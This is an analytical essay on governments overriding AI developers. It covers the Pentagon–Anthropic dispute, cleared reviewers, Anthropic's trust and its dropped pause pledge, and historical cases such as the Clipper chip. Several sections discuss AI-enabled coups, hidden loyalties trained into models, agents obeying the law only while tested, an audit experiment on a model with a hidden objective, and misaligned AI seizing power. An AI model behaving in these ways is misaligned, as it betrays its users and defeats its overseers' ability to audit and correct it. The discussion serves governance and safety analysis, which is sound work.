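When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its AI, the company's staff had no need to protest because their chief executive had already refused. In late February, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their own leaders to hold to Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The signatories feared that the Pentagon would get each company to agree by persuading it that the others were about to give in.

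Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned a week after the company announced its Pentagon agreement. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement at about the same time.

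Neither company withdrew. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms within days, but customers were complaining as loudly as staff, so it is hard to say how much the employees contributed. Workers had a more traceable effect in court, where Judge Lin cited their brief on how the government's actions chilled debate.

The most likely reason staff achieved less in 2026 than in 2018 is that refusing the military had become far riskier for their employers. Google could drop Maven in 2018 and lose only one small contract. By March 2026 the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and several competitors were ready to replace any company that pulled out. The 2026 protests were also small compared with the one at OpenAI in 2023, when nearly all employees threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A company can replace a single executive who resigns,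 even if the departure is embarrassing.

### Reviewers without clearances

The employees who signed these letters had read about the contracts, but once work is classified, most of a developer's staff can't find out what the model does. US security rules require a contractor's chief executive and security officers to hold clearances. Other directors can go without clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified information, but they then oversee the company without knowing about all of its work. Frontier developers employ many foreign citizens, who normally can't get a US clearance. Even people with clearances can see classified information only if officials agree that they need to know it.

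Suppose a safety team tests a model and approves it for military use. Six months later, engineers on the classified network loosen its filters at the military's request. The military is now using a version the team never approved, and the team has no way of knowing about the change.

A cleared reviewer could test the version that soldiers use, compare its refusals with the public model's, and report any problem to a cleared director. If the contract specified in advance that a "pass" or "fail" verdict was unclassified, the reviewer could also tell colleagues that there was a problem without revealing what it was. Reviewers who discovered illegal conduct could report it to the Pentagon's inspector general or to Congress, and federal law gives contractor employees some protection from reprisals for doing so. This option is less useful under a contract that allows all lawful uses, because a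 use that violates the developer's policy may still be legal.

The government can still withdraw the reviewer's clearance, as it did Oppenheimer's, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have rarely second-guessed such decisions. The government has good reason to want that power. Days before Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. A contract could reduce the risk of abuse without giving the company control over clearances, for example by requiring at least two cleared reviewers and suspending new uses of the model whenever there are fewer.

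### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to protect its oversight from investors through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one director at first and eventually a majority of the board.

The trust cannot veto a model or a contract. If its trustees dislike a decision, they can choose different directors, who can then replace the chief executive. This power is strong but slow to use, and Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic only three days. If Amodei had wanted to sign, the trustees could hardly have stopped him in time. Nobody has reported what part, if any, they played in his refusal.

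A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly, which is sensible in an untested arrangement, but sufficiently united investors could use it to remove the check on themselves. The trust has the same weakness as OpenAI's old board, because directors with the legal right to replace a chief executive may find that the staff won't work for anyone else.

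### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing more dangerous models, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Safety staff could therefore cite a written commitment when they wanted the company to pause.

A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models. Under its rules, the board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, but did not need the trust's consent.

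There is no public evidence that the Pentagon forced the change, though some people suspected it because Amodei met Hegseth on the same day. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, and a person familiar with the matter told CNN that the revision had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side or close to it, but they fit the known facts. The Pentagon was demanding changes to the usage policy, which Anthropic refused, and is not known to have asked for anything about pauses. Still, talks with the Pentagon had begun the previous autumn, so the timing doesn't rule out some influence.

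The argument for dropping the pledge is that if one cautious company pauses, less careful ones might simply take the lead. The argument against is that a company under competitive pressure especially needs a rule it can't waive. A safety researcher at Anthropic who thinks a model is too dangerous must now also persuade managers that the company is far enough ahead to stop. Managers may sometimes agree. Anthropic delayed training its next model that November, though no pledge required it to.

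## Whether captured developers could bring about a catastrophe

The overrides of 2025 and 2026 mostly did repairable damage. Anthropic lost military business, its customers went without two models for a few weeks, and some engineers resigned. But some researchers argue that capturing a developer of more capable AI could do permanent damage in two ways. A ruler could use the developer's AI to take power and keep it, or a government in an AI race could overrule safety staff who correctly think a system is too dangerous to use.

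### Taking power with obedient machines

The argument about seizing power has four premises:

1. A ruler who breaks the law needs many people to help, and some of them refuse.
2. AI could do enough of those people's work that their refusals no longer matter.
3. Whoever controls the leading developer could direct that AI.
4. Courts, legislatures and rivals would react too late.

Refusals to obey orders have sometimes mattered a great deal. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. His special forces commander later testified that Yoon told him to drag the legislators out and that he didn't do it. Within hours, the legislators voted to end martial law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and they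 may refuse. Ordinary workers can also make a coup less profitable by resisting it.

One objection to this argument is that most people obey, and a ruler can replace those who don't. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led his troops in. But a ruler can't know in advance how many people will refuse, and that uncertainty probably deters some attempts. Disobedience can also be dangerous, since generals who are free to reject an illegal order are also free to overthrow an elected government. The argument is therefore strongest against AI that obeys one person whatever the law says.

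O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for AI systems that obey the law mainly to keep their bosses out of trouble. The threat of prison or a lawsuit does not deter these systems. They imagine a prisoner who has been disrespectful and who will lose his eyesight without a daily dose of medicine. A human official told to withhold the medicine might refuse out of conscience or fear of being sued, but an AI system with no commitment to the law would have neither reason to refuse.

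A ruler would still need people to hold streets and make arrests, but he would need fewer people overall if AI did the planning, intelligence work and administration. There is some evidence that AI could do this work. Frontier models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, which takes skill. But no government is known to have replaced so many officials or soldiers with AI that their refusal to follow orders would no longer matter. O'Keefe and colleagues are writing about future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert.

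Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, identify three risk factors that connect control of AI with control of a country:

- AI loyal to office-holders: the systems openly obey a head of state, general or chief executive rather than the law or the institution.
- Hidden loyalties: the systems appear to serve their users or the public but secretly favour whoever tampered with them.
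- Exclusive access: a few people can use powerful AI capabilities, such as strategic planning or cyber offence, that nobody else has.

There are early, mild signs of each. The Pentagon proposed a contract for a model that rarely refuses, although a contract for all lawful uses still rules out illegal orders. In February 2025 users found that xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Users were able to find the instruction because Grok would reveal it, but a loyalty learned in training would be much harder to find. As for exclusive access, the US government chose the first customers for two companies' models in June 2026. But the list for Mythos 5 had more than 100 organisations, far more than a small group plotting to seize power would want.

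Someone who controls a developer doesn't necessarily control every copy of its model. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't alter a version of Claude that the military had installed. Anthropic's competitors also had comparable models, so a ruler who captured one developer would face opponents who used the others. These protections depend on several developers having similarly capable models and on customers deciding when to update their copies. They would be much weaker if one developer's models became far more capable than the rest, or if a government had a similar hold over all the developers.

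The American courts were fairly slow in 2026. Judge Lin blocked the ban on Anthropic within a month, but some customers had already left, and the controls on Fable 5 ended before any judge ruled on them. Still, replacing a state's workforce would normally take years, which would leave time for elections, lawsuits and strikes. The argument depends on AI progress becoming so fast that one project gains an overwhelming lead within months, which is its most speculative step. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI might then become the world's government in practice, and also lists "Not much" among the possible outcomes. If progress were slower, officials could still do a lot of harm by misusing AI gradually, but other institutions would have a better chance of stopping them.

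### Racing to deploy an unsafe system

The safety argument applies even if the government isn't tyrannical. Its premises are that developers can't reliably control very capable AI, that their safety staff will recognise a dangerous system, that a government in a race will overrule those staff, and that nobody can undo the result.

Developers do have trouble controlling their systems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, write that getting an AI agent to act reliably as its user intends is an unsolved technical problem. The break-ins of 2026 show that the problem also arises in practice. A sceptic can reply that companies survived those incidents and learned from them, as they do with most faulty software. But a more capable system might resist correction, so that developers couldn't learn from the first serious failure. This is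 an extrapolation, because no system has yet put itself permanently beyond human control.

Safety staff may also miss the danger or be unsure about it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that new capabilities can surprise a model's own developers, and that some dangers could arise before training has finished. An official who overrules an uncertain warning may be acting reasonably, particularly if a rival country really is close behind. But a delay of a few months usually does less harm than an irreversible accident.

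The evidence is mixed on whether a government would overrule such a warning. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ranked the risks of moving slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. But in June, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it considered safe. Competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause, with no public evidence of government pressure, so companies can evidently race without a government pushing them.

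Barnett and Scher give ratings that support this point:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government project races ahead | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies race under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

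These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who expect catastrophe by default, not measurements. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as equally high whether companies or a racing government develop it. They expect a government takeover of development to reduce misuse, because fewer people would get the technology, but to increase the risks of war and dictatorship. The race itself seems to be the main cause of unsafe deployment, whether companies or governments are racing.

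A state project might do better if it used its power to slow down. It could end the competition between American companies and, if it was well ahead of China, use its lead for testing. It could also guard the model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A company at that level can probably stop organised criminals and disloyal staff, but not the most capable states. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that protecting weights from such states may be impossible without government help.

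But a government can help companies protect their weights without taking over their decisions. It might also find it very hard to slow down, because if it had set up a project to beat China, it would have to tell voters that it had stopped while ahead. Once the public knew about the hydrogen bomb, Truman felt unable to delay it even for a study. No state has run a frontier AI project on this scale, so whether one would pause is untested.

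The two dangers could also make each other worse. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a person who seized power with AI would have to trust the AI, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. Misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers didn't intend, would then have a good opportunity to take power themselves. The commenter concedes that an AI that took over a country and handed it to the plotter as instructed would at least have shown that it obeyed people.

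### Companies that answer to no electorate

Many people fear that developers are the threat and government is the check, the reverse of the argument so far. Nobody votes for a chief executive, and the three risk factors apply to executives too. Executives are better placed than any minister to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, because their engineers train it. They can also keep the best version for themselves. Even a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to keep him out, as happened in 2023 when OpenAI's was reinstated within a week.

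A government can respond to the threat of a coup by an AI developer with subpoenas, inspections and, if necessary, force. If states never overrode developers, preventing such a coup would depend on the conscience of the company's staff. Belfield thinks a joint project run by the United States, its allies and companies would be more legitimate than one run by a large technology company.

Companies still have less power to hurt people than governments do. Google can't imprison anyone, and its customers and engineers can leave. A company that wanted to rule would have to take control of the police and army or build a substitute, while a president already lawfully commands both. For now, an AI-assisted seizure of power seems more likely to come from the state. That could change if one company had far better AI than its government.

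The worst case may be one in which an official and an executive cooperate. If a state can investigate a developer and the developer can refuse the state, each limits the other. Capture removes the developer's ability to refuse. It may also end the state's scrutiny, because officials who depend on a developer for their own power have little reason to investigate it.

### One project or several

Capture would be simpler if there were only one AGI project, but a single project might also be easier to make safe. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these effects and tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, though it describes the question as very unclear.

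It gives specific reasons why a single project would concentrate power. If competing developers disappear, so do many of the people with the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project doesn't have to sell good AI cheaply to stay in business, so the rest of the world gets worse AI or gets it later. The project also grows closer to the government, because a single developer can get much more of the president's attention than each of ten could. Contracts and rules could reproduce some of the benefits of competition, but a powerful project might ignore them, which is harder for a company with real competitors.

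Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing between Western companies but is unsure how it would affect racing with China. Pooling America's chips could lengthen its lead and give it time to pause, but it could also prompt China to pool its own chips and try harder to steal the American model. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect but would be a much more attractive target.

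Critics reply that Forethought underrates the danger of having many projects. Each developer that trains a dangerous new model adds to the risk of losing control, and a single careless developer could harm everybody. More projects also mean more employees who might leak secrets. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that spreading development across many projects may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

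Forethought's defenders answer that one careful developer can also help everyone, for example by publishing a way to control advanced AI or persuasive evidence that current methods fail. The critics think a careless developer can do harm more easily than a careful one can prevent it. The defenders also doubt that a single project would employ fewer people, because a national effort to beat China would probably be enormous.

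Much of the disagreement depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's analysis puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and says a much higher estimate could reverse its conclusion. Its conclusion would also change if only one project could be made secure, or if regulation could not restrain several competitors. A reader who shares Barnett and Scher's pessimism has more reason to worry about humans losing control of AI, and less about which humans control it.

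In one intermediate design, a single project could do only the most expensive stage of training, while private companies adapted its models and competed to sell them. The project couldn't sell services or lobby. This would stop the race at the most dangerous stage and still give customers a choice, but everyone would depend on the same underlying model. If somebody planted a hidden loyalty in it, every company's adapted models might carry that loyalty too.

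Belfield would include allied countries in the project and offer them access to advanced chips as an incentive to join. In a podcast, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discusses the organisation's later work on a coalition modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, with voting rules that might suit a US-led group. Allies with votes could object to an American president's orders in a way that federal employees could not. But if the weights and chips were all in the United States, a president could seize them even if the allies objected.

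### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, it could also take over their duty to refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents to refuse them in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would otherwise serve their users loyally, but would not use illegal means to carry out legal orders. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the full rights of a person.

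They prefer law to a company's own ethics because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean. This is a good answer to the Pentagon's complaint about private vetoes. An agent that refuses only what the law forbids is compatible with a contract that allows all lawful uses, but Anthropic's red lines conflicted with such a contract.

Current models are good enough at legal reasoning to make the idea plausible. O'Keefe and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. But exam questions supply the relevant facts, while an agent in government might receive an order with many of them missing and be told that they are secret.

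The law may be unclear. Lin and the appeals court in Washington read the same events differently, and a model asked in March 2026 whether Hegseth could lawfully exclude Anthropic would have had no settled answer. Workshop participants discussed having agents predict how courts would rule. If courts usually defer to the president on national security, such an agent would learn to defer too. An agent that refused in every doubtful case would also be dangerous, because a weapon that failed to attack a lawful target could get allied soldiers killed.

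Law also does little against a leader with an obedient legislature, who could legalise what he wanted so that the agents could obey him. The proposal therefore protects better against a sudden illegal order than against a slow slide into dictatorship.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility. The technical part looks harder. An agent might obey the law only while someone is testing it, and whoever holds the weights can retrain it to obey an official instead. Some workshop participants also worried that placing duties on the agent would distract from the company that built it.

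### Audits and shared control of the weights

An audit for hidden loyalties looks for signs that a model secretly favours someone. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but the teams knew there was something to find. A real plotter would deny that anything was hidden and try to restrict every auditor to the fourth team's level of access.

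Audits also have to cover the version in use, including any copy retrained on a classified network. The best safeguard is probably to keep a secure record of every change to the weights and let auditors from outside the chain of command inspect it. This would still fail if the same officials controlled both the record and the auditors' clearances.

Shared control would require two or more institutions to agree before anyone could copy, alter or run the most capable model. If those institutions were the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, however, the president could order both to agree. At least one would need to be a body the president can't dismiss, such as a court, an office of Congress or an allied government. Commanders would also want a way to use the model in an emergency if another institution didn't respond, and a dishonest commander could declare an emergency to bypass that institution.

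Forethought suggests requiring a leading project to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. This would keep rivals close enough in capability to notice and resist an abuse. It would also give spies more copies to steal, so a government worried mainly about China would oppose it.

### Safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a single US project is a good idea, but recommends seven safety features in case the government starts one. Most are meant to get warnings from engineers to people with the power to act. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with their managers could stay anonymous by having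 someone else argue their case, and the process would have to resolve the dispute rather than just record it.

The model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a US system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. A declassified CIA report found that in its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would help if leaders didn't know about a danger, but it wouldn't have helped Oppenheimer's committee in 1949, because Truman received the committee's advice and rejected it.

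Hastings-Woodhouse therefore also wants a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what the systems may do. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks didn't evaluate their own work. Another division would monitor foreign projects and prepare for crises, including the theft of model weights, an attack by another country and an attempt to seize power from inside the project.

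Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably remove board members who voted against him, because deciding which models a government project may train is executive power under almost any definition. Congress could still make the board's approval a condition of the project's funding. A president who replaced the whole board would still get its approval, but legislators would see that he had done so unless the board's membership or votes were classified.

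## When overrides succeed and when they fail

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand in February 2026 and then sued. In June it obeyed the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 within hours. It probably responded differently because refusing would have had different consequences each time. A difference in principles can't explain it, because the same executives made both decisions less than four months apart.

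### What refusing costs a developer

Giving in to the state may cost a developer customers, staff and the ability to refuse the next demand. Refusing brings a penalty, which the developer can challenge in court. In a simple model, the developer resists when yielding would cost more than

D + pL − R

where D is what it loses while the case is in court, p is the chance that the penalty stands, L is the further loss if it does, and R is what it gains in reputation from resisting.

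Suppose D is $0.8 billion, p is 0.4, L is $5 billion and R is $0.5 billion. These figures are invented. The threshold is then 0.8 + (0.4 × 5) − 0.5 = $2.3 billion. The developer should accept a demand that would cost it $1.5 billion and fight one that would cost $3 billion. The threshold moves a lot with the circumstances:

| Invented situation | D | p | L | R | Threshold ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
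| Starting figures | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| The case lasts three times as long | 2.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| The same long case, which the developer is certain to win | 2.4 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| A judge quickly suspends the penalty | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Delay alone can be enough for the state to get its way, even against a developer that is certain to win in court. The developer still loses $2.4 billion while it waits, so it should accept any demand that costs less than $1.9 billion. US courts can strike down an unlawful order, but they seldom make the government compensate a company for business lost in the meantime. A company with only $1 billion in the bank might fail before the court rules.

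Officials can also raise p by punishing a company under two laws at once, as Hegseth did. If each penalty independently had a 40% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 64% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold would rise from $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion. This calculation overstates the effect in Anthropic's case, because both courts looked at the same events and the penalty that survived was narrow.

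No developer knows these numbers in advance, and some executives would refuse certain demands whatever the consequences. The model is useful mainly for showing where the pressure comes from. Anthropic got an injunction 17 days after it sued, which kept D down for the measures that threatened it most. D was higher for the designation that the appeals court left in place, because Anthropic waited more than six months for that ruling.

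### What punishing costs the state

An official who threatens a developer and is refused must decide whether to carry out the threat. Punishing the developer may deprive the state of a product it uses, but it also warns other developers. The threat is credible only if deterring them matters more to the state than keeping the product.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the same ministry is negotiating with four other developers and values its preferred terms at $2 billion from each. If punishing the first developer makes each of the others 10 percentage points more likely to accept, the punishment is worth 4 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $0.8 billion to the ministry. If losing the first developer's product would cost the ministry $1.2 billion, it would lose more than it gained by carrying out the threat, so the threat is a bluff. Once another supplier can do most of the work, that cost may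 fall to $0.3 billion, and the ministry gains by carrying out the threat.

This helps to explain why the Pentagon recruited Anthropic's competitors while it argued with Anthropic. The six-month phase-out also made the punishment less disruptive for the military, which could keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement. But punishing one developer as an example to others can backfire if a court publicly strikes down the penalty, because other developers then learn that refusing is safer than they thought.

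### Twelve cases compared

In the table, "united" refers to the people who faced the demand.

| Case | Lever | Could the state manage without them? | Court review | Public at the time? | United? | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb advisers, 1949–50 | President's decision | Yes, other physicists were willing | None | No | Advisers yes, commissioners no | Succeeded |
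| Steel mills, 1952 | Seizure | No | Supreme Court, within eight weeks | Yes | Owners yes | Failed |
| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | Government purchasing and export rules | No | Conflicting rulings on exports | Yes | Mostly | Failed |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Surveillance directive | No | Secret courts, which backed the state | No | No known split | Succeeded |
| Apple, 2016 | Court order | Yes, with outside help | FBI withdrew before an appeal | Yes | Yes | Failed, but the FBI got into the phone |
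| Project Maven, 2018 | Contract | Yes | None | Yes | No | Google left, the Pentagon kept Maven |
| Ant, 2020–23 | Halted share listing | Needed nothing from it | None | Yes | Unknown | Succeeded |
| Anthropic's red lines, 2026 | Blacklisting | Increasingly | One win for each side | Yes | Yes | Mixed: exclusion stood, so did the red lines |
| CAISI's director, 2026 | Removal | Yes | None | Partly | Unknown | Succeeded |
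| Manus, 2026 | Blocked sale, reported exit bans | Needed nothing from it | None | Partly | Unknown | Succeeded |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Export order | Needed only its withdrawal | No ruling in time | Yes | No known split | Succeeded |
| Nvidia, 2026 | President's lobbying | No | None | Yes | Board yes, but many staff disagreed with it | Got its way, though the cause is disputed |

Maven is in the table for comparison, since the Pentagon did not try to force Google to stay. Of the three outright failures, the Clipper chip is the most relevant to AI, because the government wanted a whole industry to change how it designed its products.

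### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s, companies and private citizens could get encryption that investigators would struggle to break. The FBI feared criminals would use it to defeat court-ordered wiretaps. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, a telephone microchip called Clipper that would encrypt calls more strongly than most products on sale but still allow officials to decrypt them.

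The method was called key escrow. The computer scientist Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that each encrypted conversation would begin with a copy of its own key, which only a second key known to the government could unlock. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it only to investigators with legal authority. Vice President Al Gore thought this "elegantly" avoided a hard choice between privacy and policing.

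Use of the Clipper chip was voluntary. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the government planned to buy so many Clipper devices that the rest of the market would follow. Export rules added to the pressure. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies that didn't want to make two versions of a product often sold the weaker, exportable one at home as well. FBI documents that the privacy group EPIC obtained, and describes in *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, show that the bureau thought Clipper-style encryption had to be compulsory.

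Of the 320 public comments the government received on the plan in 1993, two were favourable. Twenty-six large computer companies criticised the plan through their trade association, although one of them, AT&T, had agreed to put the chip in its own phone. More than 50,000 people signed an online petition against it. The government still adopted the standard for its own purchases in February 1994. A poll the next month found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

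Then Blaze, who worked at AT&T's laboratories, found a flaw. A Clipper phone would decrypt a call only if the call came with a valid data field that led officials to the right key. But the phone checked the field with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could try false fields until one passed, typically after tens of thousands of attempts. The two callers would then have a strongly encrypted call that the government couldn't decrypt. Blaze published his finding in mid-1994, and Kehl and colleagues call it the final blow to the chip.

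The administration gave up on the chip but continued to pursue key recovery. In July 1996 it proposed that private companies hold the keys. In October Gore offered to let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys instead of 40-bit keys for two years if they promised to build products with key recovery. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as many guesses to break as a 40-bit key. Companies had to show progress every six months or risk losing their export licence. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop these products, and more than fifty eventually joined. The policy still collapsed in late 1997. In September 1999 the White House announced the end of nearly all limits on exports of retail encryption.

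### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, noticed that the export rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which check whether data have changed. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that used a hash function to encrypt data. The government spent years refusing to let him export it, so he sued in February 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later struck down the encryption licensing rules because they made people get official permission before publishing, without a deadline for officials or a right to go to court. In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department's export rules. Patel found the Commerce Department rules unconstitutional too, but the government got her order suspended while it appealed.

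By contrast, Judge Charles Richey in Washington dismissed Phil Karn's case as a political question in March 1996. Karn wanted to export a disk containing source code that was already in print, in a book with more than 1,500 copies sold overseas. An appeals court sided with Bernstein in May 1999 but then decided to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The litigation therefore never produced a binding appeals ruling that a frontier developer could cite today.

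### Why the encryption policy failed

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed about a dozen people from both sides of the encryption dispute and concluded that foreign competition decided the outcome. American companies argued that customers abroad would never buy products whose keys the US government could obtain. A trade group had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones in 1993. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow, which made the companies' warning more believable.

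The warning may have been exaggerated. Stewart Baker, the National Security Agency's top lawyer early in the dispute, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He suggested that the keys for products sold in Turkey, for example, could have stayed in Turkey under Turkish courts. But nobody would have trusted a market study from the NSA, so the government had no good way to answer the warning.

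The flaw Blaze found ended the chip, but the policy lasted another three years, so the flaw can't have ended that too. A May 1997 report by leading cryptographers did broader damage, arguing that any key-recovery system on the scale the government wanted would be insecure and very expensive. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the group that coordinated the report, said it stopped officials from telling everyone to trust them.

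Industry was less united than it looked. Microsoft led the lobbying against the rules, mostly through trade associations, while the fifty companies in the alliance had officially agreed to cooperate. Some alliance members also lobbied, including Jim Bidzos, the head of the encryption company RSA, who lobbied Clinton against the rules at a fundraising event in late 1997. Gore's incentive got companies to promise cooperation without changing their minds about the rules.

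The people Jarvis and Martin interviewed disagree about how much the court rulings mattered. Richard George, a former NSA official, thought they were the main reason for the retreat. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said the papers that went to the president never mentioned the rulings as relevant. McConnell's account seems more reliable because he saw the papers, but the witnesses have reputations to defend, and some may know things that are still secret. Baker's view is the most plausible. He thought privacy groups and academics would have lost without the companies' economic argument.

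A frontier developer could make the same argument now, since foreign customers who distrust an American model can download a Chinese one. But very few companies can train a frontier model, so the government has far fewer people to pressure than it did in the 1990s, when a single student could write useful encryption.

### Six conditions

Officials should find it easier to override a developer if they have ready substitutes for its product. The Pentagon had substitutes in Maven and soon had them in its dispute with Anthropic. Grogan makes the strongest version of this argument, claiming in March 2026 that open-weight models had already caught up with closed ones for most tasks. But the NSA reportedly wanted Anthropic's Mythos a month later, which is odd if that claim was right. The Yahoo case is a counterexample, because the government won even though nobody else had Yahoo users' messages.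 In Apple's case, the FBI had a substitute and used it instead of continuing the override.

Dependence on the state should also make a developer yield, but dependence on government money doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's refusal fits, since the Pentagon contract was a tiny part of its revenue, but the company was no more dependent on government money in June, when it withdrew Fable 5. Nvidia doesn't fit either. According to Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, it reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on the day its board refused to take Huang back. The directors changed their minds five days later. Both companies needed the state's permission much more than its money. Needing permission doesn't always make a company yield, though, since the encryption companies needed export licences and still outlasted the government.

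Speed helps the state if it can do the damage before a judge acts, as it did with Fable 5. In Youngstown, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled within eight weeks. The Clipper dispute doesn't fit this pattern, because the courts took years and the government still lost the policy fight. Neither does the Yahoo case, in which the company got a ruling before it handed anything over, and lost. Whether the target can keep operating during the dispute may matter more. The steel companies' managers kept running the mills, Apple kept selling phones, and the software companies kept selling weaker encryption. All three overrides failed outright. In the model's terms, D was small in each case, though three cases can't prove much.

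Publicity doesn't always help developers. The public knew about all three overrides that failed outright, but didn't know about Yahoo's case or the 1949 advice until the decisions had been made. However, the Fable 5, Ant and Nvidia cases were also public, and the state got what it wanted. Publicity can also make it harder for officials to back down. Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment online before anyone had written the legal justification, and reversing it would have been embarrassing.

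Allies decided the Clipper dispute more clearly than any other. Compulsory key escrow would have required a new law, so a stalemate in Congress was enough to prevent it. None of the main encryption bills of the period passed, although Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) recalls impressive support for one that would have protected strong encryption. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it kept its red lines while its main competitors took the Pentagon's work. Allies can also help the state. A senator lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Elon Musk joined the campaign for Huang. The administration was divided over Nvidia, but the board's decision was still overturned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for a clear-out at the company the day before Trump supported Huang's return, according to WFTV's *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO*.

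A state's need for a product probably influences whether officials choose compulsion or exclusion more than it influences whether they succeed. Need should also make officials more careful, and China's apparent willingness to let DeepSeek return to Nvidia's chips fits this. But Hegseth punished Anthropic when Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, and Truman seized the steel mills because he needed steel.

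None of the six conditions holds in every case. The two that seem to be the best predictors of the result are whether the state can stop the company's business immediately and whether the company needs a permission that only the state can give. Even these predict poorly when the dispute is over a whole industry's products rather than one company's.

### What the midterms changed

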